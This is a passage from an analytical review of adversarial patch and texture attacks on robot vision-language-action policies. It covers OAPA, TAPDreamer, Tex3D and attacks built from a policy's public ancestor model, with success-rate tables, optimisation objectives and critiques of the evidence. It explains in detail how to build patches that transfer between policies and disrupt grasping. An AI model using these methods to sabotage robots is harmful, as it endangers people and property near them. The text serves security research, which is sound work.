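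VLA-Hijack's lead over UADA is also uncertain and may be smaller than the table shows. For the patch made from BridgeData V2 images, Fu and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 35.9% on the OpenVLA copies, while Wang and colleagues report 57.0% in one version of their paper and 100% in another. Fu and colleagues apparently optimised the older attacks for a quarter as many steps, though they report that transfer to UniVLA had stopped improving well before the end.

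When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression term, transfer to UniVLA fell almost to the level of the older attacks. Changing the weight of the injection term made less difference, and average failure rates ranged from 64.3% to 74.3%. As with UPA-RFAS, most of the transfer seems to come from pushing the image features away from their normal values. Wang, Xu and Li found that VLA-Hijack changed features across much of the image, well beyond the arm.

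They also ran the attack against π0, apparently with a patch optimised on π0. The success rate fell from 92% to 21%, compared with a fall to 76% under UPA-RFAS and 82% under EDPA. Their description of VLA-Hijack covers only the suppression term, and they note that patches optimised for π0 often looked irregular. The attack may therefore not need a patch that looks like an arm to people.

Fu and colleagues report no test on a physical arm. Even in the setting they call "Real-to-Sim", all 12 victim models controlled the simulated arm in LIBERO.

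### What counts as a different body

The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning (2026)* describes cross-embodiment transfer as keeping the task while changing the robot's shape, sensors, mechanics or the meaning of its commands. In patch research, the phrase can refer to three different tests. The attacker's images, or the surrogate's training data, may show a different arm from the victim's. The finished patch may face a different arm in a simulator. Or it may face a different physical arm. The main experiments compare as follows:

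| Experiment | Arm in the attacker's images | Arm under attack | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 patches in LIBERO (Wang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, Fu and colleagues) | WidowX | Simulated Panda | Scene, camera, model's training |
| LIBERO patches on LLaRA (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated Panda | Simulated UR5 | Policy, scene, camera, tasks |
| Printed UADA patch (Wang and colleagues) | Probably WidowX | Physical UR10e | Scene, camera, printing |
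| Printed TMA patch (Li and colleagues) | Simulated Panda | Physical Franka | Scene, camera, printing |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the robot's body. When a patch made from BridgeData V2 images does badly in LIBERO, the cause could be the arm, the scene or the camera. Successful transfer is somewhat more informative. VLA-Hijack's patches made from WidowX images worked almost as well as those made from images of the Panda, so changing the arm probably weakened them little, unless some other change compensated for it.

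That still doesn't prove that the patches exploit a general need to locate the arm. The general OpenVLA model was trained on recordings of many robots, including Franka arms, so the surrogate may have learned what the victim's arm looks like. A patch that disturbs features broadly could also work on any arm without imitating one. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* supports this possibility. Its patches worked about as well in LIBERO whether they were made with images from LIBERO or BridgeData V2, even though the surrogate had no robot training.

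The UR10e test is the closest to a change of physical arm, but its 43% is hard to interpret because there were no repeated trials without the patch. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports a larger physical test, which used π0 policies on a PiPER arm. Printed EDPA patches lowered average success from 68.0% to 20.3% over four tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The camera's viewpoint varied at random, so the effect doesn't seem to require one exact view. However, object positions and sensing conditions also varied, and the test used only one type of arm.

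Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, moved an adversarial sphere from a simulated two-armed robot to a real one. This tests transfer from simulation to reality, but not to a different type of body.

### An experiment that changes only the body

As of December 2026, no published patch study appears to keep the policy fixed and change only the arm or only the camera. The nearest case is an attack on training simulators that tampers with the collision shapes of objects. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) reports tests of the same tampered objects with Franka, OpenArm and PiPER arms. On the OpenArm, success fell by an average of 40.2 percentage points. But each arm had a newly trained policy, and the attack doesn't work through the camera.

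A direct test would need one policy that can control two arms with the same weights. The policy in *Cloak* shows that this is possible, although one that normally sees its gripper would be a better subject. Researchers could make one patch from images of arm A and another from images of arm B, then test both patches on both arms. The table, objects, lighting, camera and patch position would stay the same. Suppose the patches spoiled these shares of otherwise successful attempts:

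| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made with arm A | 80% | 20% |
| Patch made with arm B | 15% | 75% |

This invented result would mean that each patch exploits how one robot body looks. If all four figures were near 75%, the patches would be exploiting something the two set-ups share, which could be the need to find the arm or a general weakness in the image features. To tell which, the researchers could repeat the attack while suppressing equally large areas of background instead of the arm. If both patches did little to arm B, the policy might be more robust when controlling that arm.

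Each arm would need its own baseline success rate, measured without a patch, because models often do worse with unfamiliar bodies even without an attack. *XEWorld* (2026) documents this in models that predict video from a robot's actions. When the models received joint positions as numbers, an unfamiliar robot often warped or dissolved in the predicted video while handling an object.

Swapping the arm changes both its appearance and its mechanics, but a simulator can separate the two. Researchers could change the arm's outer surface and leave its joints alone, or control arm B while drawing arm A in the camera image. Moving the camera with the same arm would be a separate test. With 200 attempts per combination, chance would typically shift each rate by no more than about seven percentage points, accurate enough to tell 80% from 20%. In a physical version, researchers could test the two arms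 in turn at the same table, with the same camera and printed sheet.

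## Patches rendered into the scene: OAPA on five policies

Pasted patches made on OpenVLA did little more harm to π0 than random colours did. The Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), which Liu and colleagues posted in November 2026, had a much larger effect. Its patch is a flat square, 25 centimetres wide, that the simulator renders under an object the robot has to handle. Liu and colleagues optimised the patch on FastWAM, a world action model that learns to predict video during training but generates none while it controls the robot. With this patch in the scene, π0 completed 24.25% of its attempts, although they had not used π0 in the optimisation.

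### From the table top to two camera images

FastWAM receives one image from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the robot's wrist, so the search has to work out how each candidate patch would look in both. A point that lies X to the side of a camera's axis, Y above or below it and Z in front of the lens appears in the image at

u = f X / Z + u₀
v = f Y / Z + v₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. Suppose f is 250 pixels for both cameras. From a metre away, the 25-centimetre patch is about 62 pixels wide. From 25 centimetres away, it is 250 pixels wide, more than the whole width of a 224-pixel image. A patch under the target can therefore fill much of the wrist camera's view just as the gripper closes in. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, argue that a moving wrist camera neutralises ordinary flat patches because perspective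 distorts them. OAPA includes that distortion in the optimisation.

The scene's depth then determines which parts of the patch each camera can see. For every pixel q, the simulator supplies the distance to the nearest surface, and the search compares it with the distance to the patch:

V(q) = 1 if d_patch(q) ≤ d_scene(q), otherwise 0
I′ = (1 − V) ⊙ I + V ⊙ P

I is the camera image, P is the projected patch, and V replaces the mask in the pasting formula. If the patch is 100 centimetres away at some pixel and a bowl in front of it is 92 centimetres away, the pixel keeps the bowl's colour. The search can't benefit from painting over the bowl or the gripper, as pasted patches sometimes do. It also gains little from the middle of the pattern while the object stands on it.

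Liu and colleagues apply the same random rotation, brightness and contrast changes to the patch in both views. For the tests, they turn these variations off, and the simulator renders the finished patch as part of the scene. The patch stays in place when the robot lifts the object.

### Aiming at the last features before the action

OAPA looks for the patch that most changes the last internal features of FastWAM's action expert, just before the model converts them into movements. Liu and colleagues made one patch with each of two measures of change. In their simplest form, with h for the features without the patch and h′ for those with it, they are

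relative RMS distance = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖
cosine distance = 1 − cos(h′, h)

If h = (3, 4) and the patch doubles the features to (6, 8), the RMS distance is 1 but the cosine distance is 0, because the direction is the same. If the patch instead changes them to (4, −3), the RMS distance is 1.41 and the cosine distance is 1.

Changing earlier features is less reliable, because the change may not affect later stages. *PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in FastWAM by attacking 30 layers one at a time. FastWAM's action part reads the image through keys, which determine which parts of the image it uses, and values, which determine what it receives from those parts. Attack strength correlated weakly with how far the patch moved a layer's keys (0.32) and moderately with how far it moved the values (0.53). In layer 20, attacking the keys alone reduced task success to zero, while attacking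 keys and values together left it at 91.5%.

Wu and colleagues then made patches against several layers at once. FastWAM still completed 47.5% of attempts when they chose the layers whose keys and values moved furthest, but only 1.5% when they chose the layers where a short trial attack had most increased what the action part was reading. OAPA targets features that come after all these layers, so a change in those features has already reached the part of the model that produces movements.

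### Results on the surrogate and four other policies

The targets were two more world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Liu and colleagues also re-created four other attacks on FastWAM, including UPA-RFAS and PASA-KV, and rendered those patches at the same size in the same places.

The third, from *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), attacks only the public encoder that turns images into features for a world action model. The fourth, from *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), targets policies that refine random numbers into movements, and disturbs only the first step of that process. Each success rate below comes from 400 attempts in LIBERO.

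| Patch | FastWAM (surrogate) | LaWAM | Cosmos Policy | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.50% | 99.00% | 98.50% | 96.25% | 93.00% |
| Random colours | 62.25% | 92.25% | 86.00% | 87.50% | 76.25% |
| TAPDreamer | 41.50% | 88.50% | 82.00% | 84.75% | 74.50% |
| PASA-KV | 36.00% | 76.00% | 76.25% | 81.25% | 72.75% |
| UPA-RFAS | 48.75% | 81.00% | 74.50% | 66.25% | 49.00% |
| DRIFT | 40.75% | 56.00% | 45.00% | 55.25% | 34.75% |
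| OAPA, cosine | 32.50% | 36.75% | 38.75% | 50.00% | 26.00% |
| OAPA, RMS | 35.25% | 41.75% | 41.25% | 49.25% | 24.25% |

The RMS patch beat random colours by 38 to 52 percentage points on the four victims, far more than chance could explain. This is good evidence that a patch made on a world action model can transfer to VLAs. Surprisingly, optimising the colours made the least difference on the surrogate, where random colours alone account for more than half of the drop.

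On FastWAM itself, OAPA was hardly better than PASA-KV. Its advantage appeared on the other policies, where the RMS patch left success rates 32 to 48 points lower. DRIFT, which also acts close to the action output, was the next best on all four victims. This is surprising if image features are what different policies have in common, as the designs of UPA-RFAS and TAPDreamer assume. A possible explanation is that all five policies learned similar movements for the same LIBERO tasks, so their last features may be more alike than their image features. If so, the patches would transfer less well to a victim that had learned different tasks.

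In DRIFT's own tests, Tae and Lee made the patch on π0 and pasted it over the gripper in the wrist camera's image, which made 99.8% of attempts fail. The failure rate fell to 77.5% when they attacked the first three refinement steps instead of only the first, because the steps pulled the patch's colours in conflicting directions. Liu and colleagues made their version on FastWAM and rendered it under the target, and π0 still succeeded in 34.75% of attempts. Their test changed both the surrogate and the way the patch entered the image, so it doesn't show which change weakened the attack.

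Cosmos Policy is an even clearer case. Wu and colleagues had access to its weights, yet it still succeeded 89.2% of the time under their patch. Under OAPA's patch, which was made without those weights, it succeeded about 41% of the time. But Wu and colleagues altered only the main camera view, whereas OAPA's patch lies under the target, where both cameras can see it.

OAPA's averages also hide large differences between the suites. The next table averages the five policies, with 500 attempts behind each figure.

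| Suite | Random colours | OAPA, RMS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 61.4% | 11.2% | 50.2 points |
| Object | 90.4% | 18.8% | 71.6 points |
| Goal | 87.6% | 59.2% | 28.4 points |
| Spatial | 84.0% | 64.2% | 19.8 points |

Liu and colleagues optimised the patch on recordings from the Long suite and treated the other three suites as unseen. The Object suite partly overlaps with Long, however, because every Object task involves putting a grocery item in a basket, and several Long tasks use the same basket and some of the same groceries. Spatial and Goal are better tests of how the patch transfers to less familiar tasks, and the optimised colours mattered much less on those suites. On Spatial, FastWAM did no worse with the RMS patch (58%) than with random colours (55%).

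### The same patch elsewhere on the table

Liu and colleagues also laid the finished patches at three fixed positions on the table, chosen without regard to the objects. These are the success rates for the RMS patch, with the random patch under the target for comparison:

| Policy | Random, under target | RMS, lower left | RMS, centre | RMS, lower right | RMS, under target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
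| FastWAM | 62.25% | 76.00% | 77.75% | 85.25% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 92.25% | 84.25% | 80.25% | 91.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 86.00% | 80.25% | 76.75% | 88.00% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.50% | 86.25% | 75.25% | 85.50% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 76.25% | 72.75% | 50.00% | 77.00% | 24.25% |

The patch lost most of its effect on four of the five policies when it was placed away from the target. FastWAM did better with the optimised patch elsewhere on the table than with a random-colour patch under the object. Only π0 remained seriously impaired, and only when the patch lay in the centre. No random patch was tested at the three fixed positions, so any large, colourful square on the table could have caused part of the drops of up to 22 points on the other four policies.

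The optimisation always placed the patch under a task object, so this test combines the effect of moving the patch farther from the grasp with the effect of putting it in a position it wasn't optimised for. A patch optimised for the centre of the table might do better there, but an attacker who has only the finished sheet still has to place it under the right object.

### Moving the patch to another object

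This dependence on position lets the attacker choose which part of a task to spoil. Liu and colleagues found six LIBERO tasks, all in the Long suite, in which the robot has to move two objects. They moved the patch from under the first object to under the second, without changing the patch's colours, and ran 60 attempts per policy.

With the RMS patch under the second object, the five policies together completed ten of 300 attempts. In 253 of the 290 failures (87%), the robot first completed the first object's part of the task. In the videos, most of these failures occurred while the robot was handling the second object. π0 completed the first object's part in only 63% of its failures, so the patch often disturbed it from farther away.

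"Object-associated" describes where the attacker puts the patch, and the pattern doesn't have to identify a mug or a carton. A simpler explanation is that the patch disrupts whatever the robot does near it, which also fits the results from the rest of the table.

This test had no random patch, so it is unclear how much the colours contributed. In the main test, TAPDreamer's patch was barely more effective than random colours against OpenVLA-OFT, yet with that patch under the second object, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 57% of attempts. Even an ineffective pattern may therefore do considerable harm in that position. With OAPA's patch, though, the completion rate was 3%, and the optimised colours probably caused a large part of the difference.

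### What the attacker has to know, and what happened on a real robot

OAPA's attacker needs to know nothing about the victim policy except its name, but needs the exact geometry of the scene. In a workplace, errors in measuring that geometry would shift the patch or hide the wrong parts of it. The attacker needs depth information only during optimisation, because objects in front of a real patch block the camera's view of it.

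The attacker must then slide a brightly coloured sheet, longer than a dinner fork, under an object before the robot reaches for it. People could easily notice the sheet, and it would lose most of its effect if someone put the object down elsewhere, but in LIBERO each object starts in nearly the same place every time.

The surrogate and victims also share the LIBERO benchmark. All five policies learned its tasks with the same simulated arm and camera views, and the patch came from recordings of those tasks. Because the experiment changes little besides the policy, it is a clean test of transfer between models, but it doesn't test whether a patch made in one room works in another.

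Liu and colleagues printed both patches and state that the prints disrupted a real robot's tasks. The main paper doesn't give success rates or the number of trials, or name the robot, and it leaves the set-up and detailed results to a supplement. Without those figures, readers can conclude only that a printed patch had some effect at least once, and can't tell how much of the simulated effect carried over to the real robot or whether a random print would have done the same.

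Wu and colleagues tested their patch on a physical Piper arm controlled by FastWAM. With the patch, the robot failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks that it could complete at least sometimes without it. They had repeated the whole optimisation on that arm's own copy of FastWAM, so this was a white-box attack and did not test transfer between policies.

### TAPDreamer and the corner of the image

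TAPDreamer needs less information than OAPA. Xuanyu Lu and colleagues used only the public image encoder and six video frames from one task. Their search maximises the absolute change in the encoder's output, averaged over all positions in the image. In LIBERO, the patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch left it at 81.45%. The same patch left two versions of DreamWAM, another world action model, at 1.45% and 1.00%. On a separate benchmark, RoboTwin, a patch made the same way left FastWAM at 0% and Motus at 10.6%.

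A patch in a corner can do this because an attention layer in the encoder combines information from different parts of the image. Before that layer, less than 1% of the change in the features (measured by its squared size) lay outside the area of the patch. That share rose to 71% after the layer and 79% in the encoder's final output, but stayed at about 1% with a random patch. The optimised patch also shifted the features in almost the same direction in every scene, which explains why six frames from one task were enough.

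But this attack depends on the patch's exact placement in the image. Software pasted the patch into the upper-left corner of the main view, covering 13% of that view, or 6.5% of the two camera images combined. When Xuanyu Lu and colleagues moved the unchanged patch to the other corners, FastWAM's success rose to between 93.5% and 95%, about the same as with random patches there. A new patch optimised for any of those corners reduced success to zero again. A rendered patch appears in a different part of the image in each task, and in the wrist view it moves constantly. This is probably why TAPDreamer left FastWAM with 41.5% success in OAPA's test instead of zero.

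The TAPDreamer paper also tests transfer in the opposite direction, from VLAs to a world action model. Patches made on VLAs with UPA-RFAS and UADA left FastWAM with success rates of 76.55% and 75.85%, only about five points below its rate with a random patch. OAPA transferred well from FastWAM to VLAs, but the two tests differ too much to show that transfer works in only one direction. The VLA patches used older attacks, and software pasted them into the image.

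Xuanyu Lu and colleagues report that TAPDreamer reduced FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20% on an SO-101 arm, with 50 trials per condition. The DreamWAM result measures transfer, because they reused FastWAM's patch unchanged. They never state that they printed the patch. Their ethics statement also contradicts their account of the SO-101 trials, because it describes all the experiments as simulated, with the attack made by modifying the model's input images. Even if the trials used a real arm, software may have pasted the patch into the camera's images, so the figures aren't evidence of how well a printed patch works.

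### Textures on the object itself

Unlike a sheet under a bowl, a pattern on the bowl's surface moves with the bowl when the robot lifts it. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) optimises such textures with two renderers. LIBERO's simulator draws the scene, and a second renderer draws the target object in the same position and light. The second renderer can compute how each colour on the object affects the image, which the simulator can't do. The optimisation gives more weight to moments when the image is changing quickly, such as the start of a grasp.

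Untargeted textures made with access to the policy under attack caused average failure rates of 88.1% on OpenVLA, 76.0% on OpenVLA-OFT, 71.8% on π0 and 69.3% on π0.5. With random-noise textures, the failure rates were 31.1%, 6.5%, 10.7% and 7.4%, respectively. Textures made using OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail in 28% to 37% of attempts, depending on the suite.

*UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found almost no transfer from OpenVLA to π0.5. It optimised one texture for all ten tasks in a suite, whereas *Tex3D* uses a separate texture for each task. Textures optimised with access to the victim's weights reduced average success across OpenVLA and π0.5 from 90.0% to 48.4%. Textures made on OpenVLA left π0.5 with 92% to 97% success, compared with 95% to 98% for noise textures. In the opposite direction, textures made on π0.5 left OpenVLA with only 26% to 61% success.

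Part of this asymmetry comes from OpenVLA's general sensitivity to how objects look. Even a noise texture on the bowl reduced OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite to 53%, while π0.5 still reached 98%. The adversarial bowl texture made on π0.5 did about as much damage to OpenVLA (26% success) as the one made on OpenVLA (25%). So how well a texture transfers may depend more on how fragile the victim is than on how similar the two policies are. The tasks and *Tex3D*'s use of a new texture for each one may also matter.

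Dai and colleagues tested only in simulation. Chen and colleagues 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of their objects for a Franka arm with a single camera, and ran 100 trials per task. The robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the textured objects as positions varied. It failed in 40.8% to 50.8% with a flat patch based on the attack by Wang and colleagues, and in 49.8% to 56.6% with a version of the patch optimised over random transformations.

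The main text doesn't name the policy that controlled the arm or give its failure rate with the ordinary printed objects, so the share of failures due to the texture is unknown. If the robot normally failed in 20% of trials, the texture would have caused failures in about 59% of the trials that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between the attacks is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the normal failure rate, provided the tasks and conditions were the same. The failure rate was at least ten percentage points higher with the textured objects than with either kind of flat patch.

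## Attacks made from the public model a policy was trained from

OAPA and UPA-RFAS both need a working robot policy as the surrogate. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Xiaoyi Pang, Haoyue Feng and colleagues, posted in October 2026) assumes an attacker who has none. The attacker has only a public set of robot images with instructions and the public vision-language model that the victim's developers started from, which the paper calls the ancestor. The attacker never sees the weights or commands of the victim or any similar policy. The attack is untargeted.

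Pang and colleagues present this as the first attack of its kind, although Xu and colleagues had already made some EDPA patches on base models as a side test. The general idea is older. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that image-captioning and question-answering models inherit weaknesses from the public models they are built on. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found the same for image models retrained for new tasks, and the weakness carried over more strongly when the retraining changed only a small part of the model.

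### Why a weakness might survive robot training

Fine-tuning starts from the public model's weights and adjusts them in small steps. If a feature already helps to separate a bowl from the table, robot training is likely to leave it mostly unchanged. Robot data are also narrow. OpenVLA was fine-tuned on 970,000 recordings of arms handling objects, whereas the components of Prismatic-7B, the public model it started from, probably learned from trillions of pieces of text and images, according to *OpenVLA*. If the features survive fine-tuning, patterns that corrupt them in the public model may also work against the policy.

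However, robot training is extensive. OpenVLA's developers updated all 7 billion parameters and went through the data 27 times. Each recording contains many images, so this stage was far larger than the last stage of Prismatic's own training, which used about a million samples. In one of their tests, policies with a retrained vision encoder succeeded in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 46.7% for policies with a frozen one. *VLM4VLA* (2026) also found that freezing the encoder made policies worse, especially those built on PaliGemma, the public model π0.5 was built from.

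*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic. In Prismatic's middle layers, the features for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" formed separate groups, but in OpenVLA they overlapped. OpenVLA also did much worse than Prismatic with traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols, and matched it only on colours. Part of that gap may come from the test, because OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the right picture while Prismatic only had to answer a question about the picture.

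An attack made on Prismatic can work on OpenVLA, which was trained from it, if the pattern that disturbs Prismatic's image features also disturbs OpenVLA's. The attack can work even if OpenVLA's later layers now use those features differently, so it requires less of the original model to survive training than reading a traffic sign does.

### Scrambling the image, then erasing the objects

The first of the paper's three attacks, vision disruption, targets the image squares after the projector has converted them for the language model. For each square i, the search minimises

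log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, v′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, v′ⱼ)/τ) ] + λ cos(vᵢ, v′ᵢ)

Here vᵢ and v′ᵢ are the square's features without and with the patch, j runs over all the squares of the same image, and τ and λ are constants. The first term is low when a clean square matches its own patched version no better than it matches the others, so the model can no longer match objects to their positions. UPA-RFAS has a similar term that compares different images instead of different squares.

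The second term detects changes that the first can miss. Suppose there are two squares, τ is 1, and a clean square has a similarity of 0.8 with its own patched version and 0.3 with the other square's patched version. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.62. If the patch lowers both similarities by 0.3, the features have changed considerably but the fraction is still 0.62. The second term reflects the change because the square's similarity to its own patched version has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. The average is taken over all 256 squares, so the search favours patches whose effect spreads well beyond the 5% of the image they cover.

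The second attack is meant to erase the evidence for whatever the instruction mentions. It relies on the logit lens, a technique for examining the inside of a language model. A language model normally predicts a word by comparing its final features with a stored list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary and choosing the best match. The logit lens makes the same comparison with features from an earlier layer, and it also works on image squares. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that a square's late-layer features usually match words for the object shown there. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), squares showing a plate match no sensible words in the early layers, then match "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

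For each training image, Pang and colleagues choose words for the object, one of its attributes and its location, using the instruction and a description generated by the ancestor. The evidence for a word q at square i is

sᵢ(q) = hᵢ · w_q

where hᵢ is the square's features in a middle layer and w_q is the stored list for the word. The search averages this evidence over the words and squares, giving more weight to squares where it is strong in the clean image. If the bowl's square has a score of 6 and a weight of 0.9, and a square of bare table has a score of 1 and a weight of 0.1, the total is 5.5. Lowering the bowl's score to 2 cuts the total to 1.9, while lowering the table's score to zero only cuts it to 5.4.

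Although the paper calls this suppression "instruction-grounded", the instruction only determines which words the search targets. It can't affect the features of the image squares, because Prismatic processes the image before the text.

The third attack combines the two in stages. The search starts with vision disruption alone and adds the word-evidence term after a delay, but only while the patched squares already differ strongly from the clean ones. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, OpenVLA completed 39.0% of attempts under the staged attack and 42.0% under vision disruption alone. When both terms were active from the start, it completed 47.0%, so adding the word-evidence term too early made the attack weaker than leaving it out.

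### What the optimised colours add

The first two victim models were OpenVLA and UniVLA, both built on Prismatic-7B. UniVLA comes from *Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Pang and colleagues pasted the patch digitally at a random place in the camera image and kept it there for the whole attempt. Each suite had 500 attempts, and the results are averages over five patches of each kind. The comparison attacks are EDPA and UPA-RFAS, adapted to need only the ancestor. The table gives task success rates, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

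| Patch | Images used | OpenVLA, Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | OpenVLA, average | UniVLA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.4% | 68.8% | 77.4% | 49.4% | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Random noise | – | 66.2% | 48.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Plain grey | – | 62.0% | 49.4% | 57.6% | 23.6% | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| EDPA | LIBERO | 58.0% | 47.6% | 57.0% | 22.2% | 46.20% | 59.10% |
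| UPA-RFAS | LIBERO | 55.0% | 39.2% | 53.6% | 18.2% | 41.50% | 55.85% |
| Vision disruption | LIBERO | 42.0% | 35.4% | 47.0% | 17.6% | 35.50% | 48.05% |
| Word evidence | LIBERO | 48.0% | 46.2% | 54.2% | 17.2% | 41.40% | 56.50% |
| Combined | LIBERO | 39.0% | 34.2% | 46.4% | 13.2% | 33.20% | 45.95% |
| EDPA | BridgeData V2 | 56.6% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 18.2% | 44.50% | 60.00% |
| UPA-RFAS | BridgeData V2 | 54.4% | 45.6% | 56.2% | 17.0% | 43.30% | 56.65% |
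| Vision disruption | BridgeData V2 | 44.0% | 35.6% | 44.6% | 16.8% | 35.25% | 51.70% |
| Word evidence | BridgeData V2 | 45.8% | 39.8% | 47.6% | 14.5% | 36.92% | 51.10% |
| Combined | BridgeData V2 | 40.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 12.0% | 32.90% | 46.85% |

The combined patch made with LIBERO images lowered OpenVLA's success by almost 36 percentage points, but a plain grey square lowered it by nearly 21, so more than half of the drop did not come from the optimised colours. Random placement is probably the main reason, since a square can cover the bowl or the gripper. When Fu and colleagues tested UniVLA with random noise, its failure rate rose by less than two points, compared with more than 25 here.

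The combined patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 16 percentage points more than a noise patch did, and UniVLA's by 22. On both policies, the optimised colours therefore spoiled 32% of the attempts that would have succeeded with a noise patch in view. This is good evidence that a weakness in Prismatic survived in both policies, even though their developers trained them differently. UniVLA's initial robot training took only 960 hours of GPU time, compared with 21,500 for OpenVLA, but the shorter training did not obviously leave it with more of the weakness.

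By suite, the shares spoiled by the combined patch made with LIBERO images were:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 41% | 29% | 23% | 39% |
| UniVLA | 41% | 22% | 15% | 56% |

Pang and colleagues argue that the attack is strongest on tasks that require locating an object precisely, because its advantage over noise on OpenVLA was largest in the Spatial suite (27 points) and smallest in Long (8 points). But OpenVLA completed only 21.5% of Long attempts with noise in view, so the attack had few successes left to prevent. UniVLA completed many more Long attempts, and its largest loss was in that suite. Long tasks give the patch more time to cause a failure, which may matter as much as the need to locate an object precisely.

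The combined attack beat vision disruption in 15 of the 16 comparisons across suites, policies and image sets, and tied in the other. But the gain was usually only a few points, so most of the effect again comes from pushing image features away from their normal values. The word-evidence attack alone worked better with varied images. It left OpenVLA with a success rate of 41.4% when it used 500 LIBERO images, 39.2% with 500 BridgeData V2 images, and 36.9% with 6,000.

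Two of these results differ from earlier reports. OpenVLA's success rate without a patch is almost eight points below the 76.5% its developers reported, mainly because of the Object suite, where it is 68.8% instead of 88.4%. EDPA patches made on the ancestor were less than five points better than noise, whereas Xu and colleagues measured an advantage of 28 points on the same policy. Random placement may explain some of the difference in EDPA's advantage, or the adapted version of EDPA may be weaker than the original.

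Pang and colleagues also measured how much the combined patch changed OpenVLA's commands on single images. On a scale where 1 means identical commands, the score was 0.48 with the optimised patch and 0.52 with random noise. Although these scores were close, OpenVLA's success rate on the same suite was 39.0% with the optimised patch and 66.2% with random noise.

### The wrong ancestor

To test whether ancestry matters, Pang and colleagues made patches on two other public models with LIBERO images and tried them on OpenVLA.

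| Model used to make the patch | Vision disruption | Word evidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B, the ancestor | 35.5% | 41.4% | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.6% | 44.9% | 43.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 49.0% | 49.8% | 48.7% |

Success was 49.0% with random noise patches and 48.2% with plain grey ones, so the PaliGemma patches did no more harm than plain grey. The LLaVA patches were about five points more effective than noise. Pang and colleagues point out that LLaVA has the same kind of language model as Prismatic but a different vision encoder, and conclude that sharing the language model is not enough for strong transfer.

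That conclusion is fair, but the test can't show that the encoder determines whether patches transfer. PaliGemma's encoder is based on SigLIP, one of the two encoders in Prismatic, yet patches made from PaliGemma did not transfer at all. Prismatic's developers also trained it on the data mixture used for LLaVA-1.5, which could explain why LLaVA's patches retained some effect. Three models that differ in so many ways are too few to separate the causes. In practice, an attacker needs the public model the policy was trained from, or at least a closely related one.

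### Why π0.5 resists

For π0.5, Pang and colleagues made the patches on PaliGemma, its actual ancestor, with one patch for the main view and another for the wrist view. They also tested UADA patches made on OpenVLA. The average success rates were:

| Patch | LIBERO images | BridgeData V2 images |
|---|---|---|
| Vision disruption | 93.65% | 93.9% |
| Word evidence | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Combined | 93.6% | 93.2% |
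| UPA-RFAS, made on PaliGemma | 92.85% | 94.1% |
| UADA, made on OpenVLA | 87.7% | 82.9% |

π0.5 completed 96.6% of attempts without a patch, 94.6% with noise and 94.4% with plain grey. The best patch from the ancestor was only 2.4 points better than noise. Strangely, the UADA patches did more damage, although they came from a policy with a different ancestor. Whatever made them work on π0.5 can't have come from PaliGemma. Both policies have learned to control robots, so they may share a weakness that robot training creates.

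Pang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of their patches. The first is that robot training changed PaliGemma's features so much that the public model's features no longer closely match the policy's. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes two training stages of 280,000 and 80,000 steps, so the model had the opportunity to change. *SGMR* (2026) also found that further robot training moved the features of policies built on π0.5 considerably from their starting point.

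But OpenVLA's training also changed its features, and it updated every parameter. And Black and colleagues kept captions and other web data in both stages of π0.5's training, in the second stage expressly to preserve the model's visual and semantic abilities. Pang and colleagues don't measure how much either policy differs from the public model it was trained from, so the claim that π0.5 changed more is plausible but untested.

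The second explanation is that π0.5 refines each chunk of movements over ten steps, which smooths the disturbance away. This is less convincing. Each step updates the movements A by

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

where o stands for what the policy receives, including the camera images, and v is the correction it computes. The images don't change between steps, so the patch corrupts the input to all ten. If it adds the same error e to every correction, the total error is 10 × 0.1 × e = e, and nothing has been smoothed away. Repeated refinement removes an error only if later corrections work against it.

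Tae and Lee found that later refinement steps often don't correct an error introduced early. When they used a patched image for one early step and clean images for the rest, the error first shrank and then grew about threefold. With access to the weights, they made patches that caused π0.5 to fail in 99.3% of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A policy that refines its movements can therefore be very vulnerable, at least to a patch made for it and pasted over the gripper in the wrist view.

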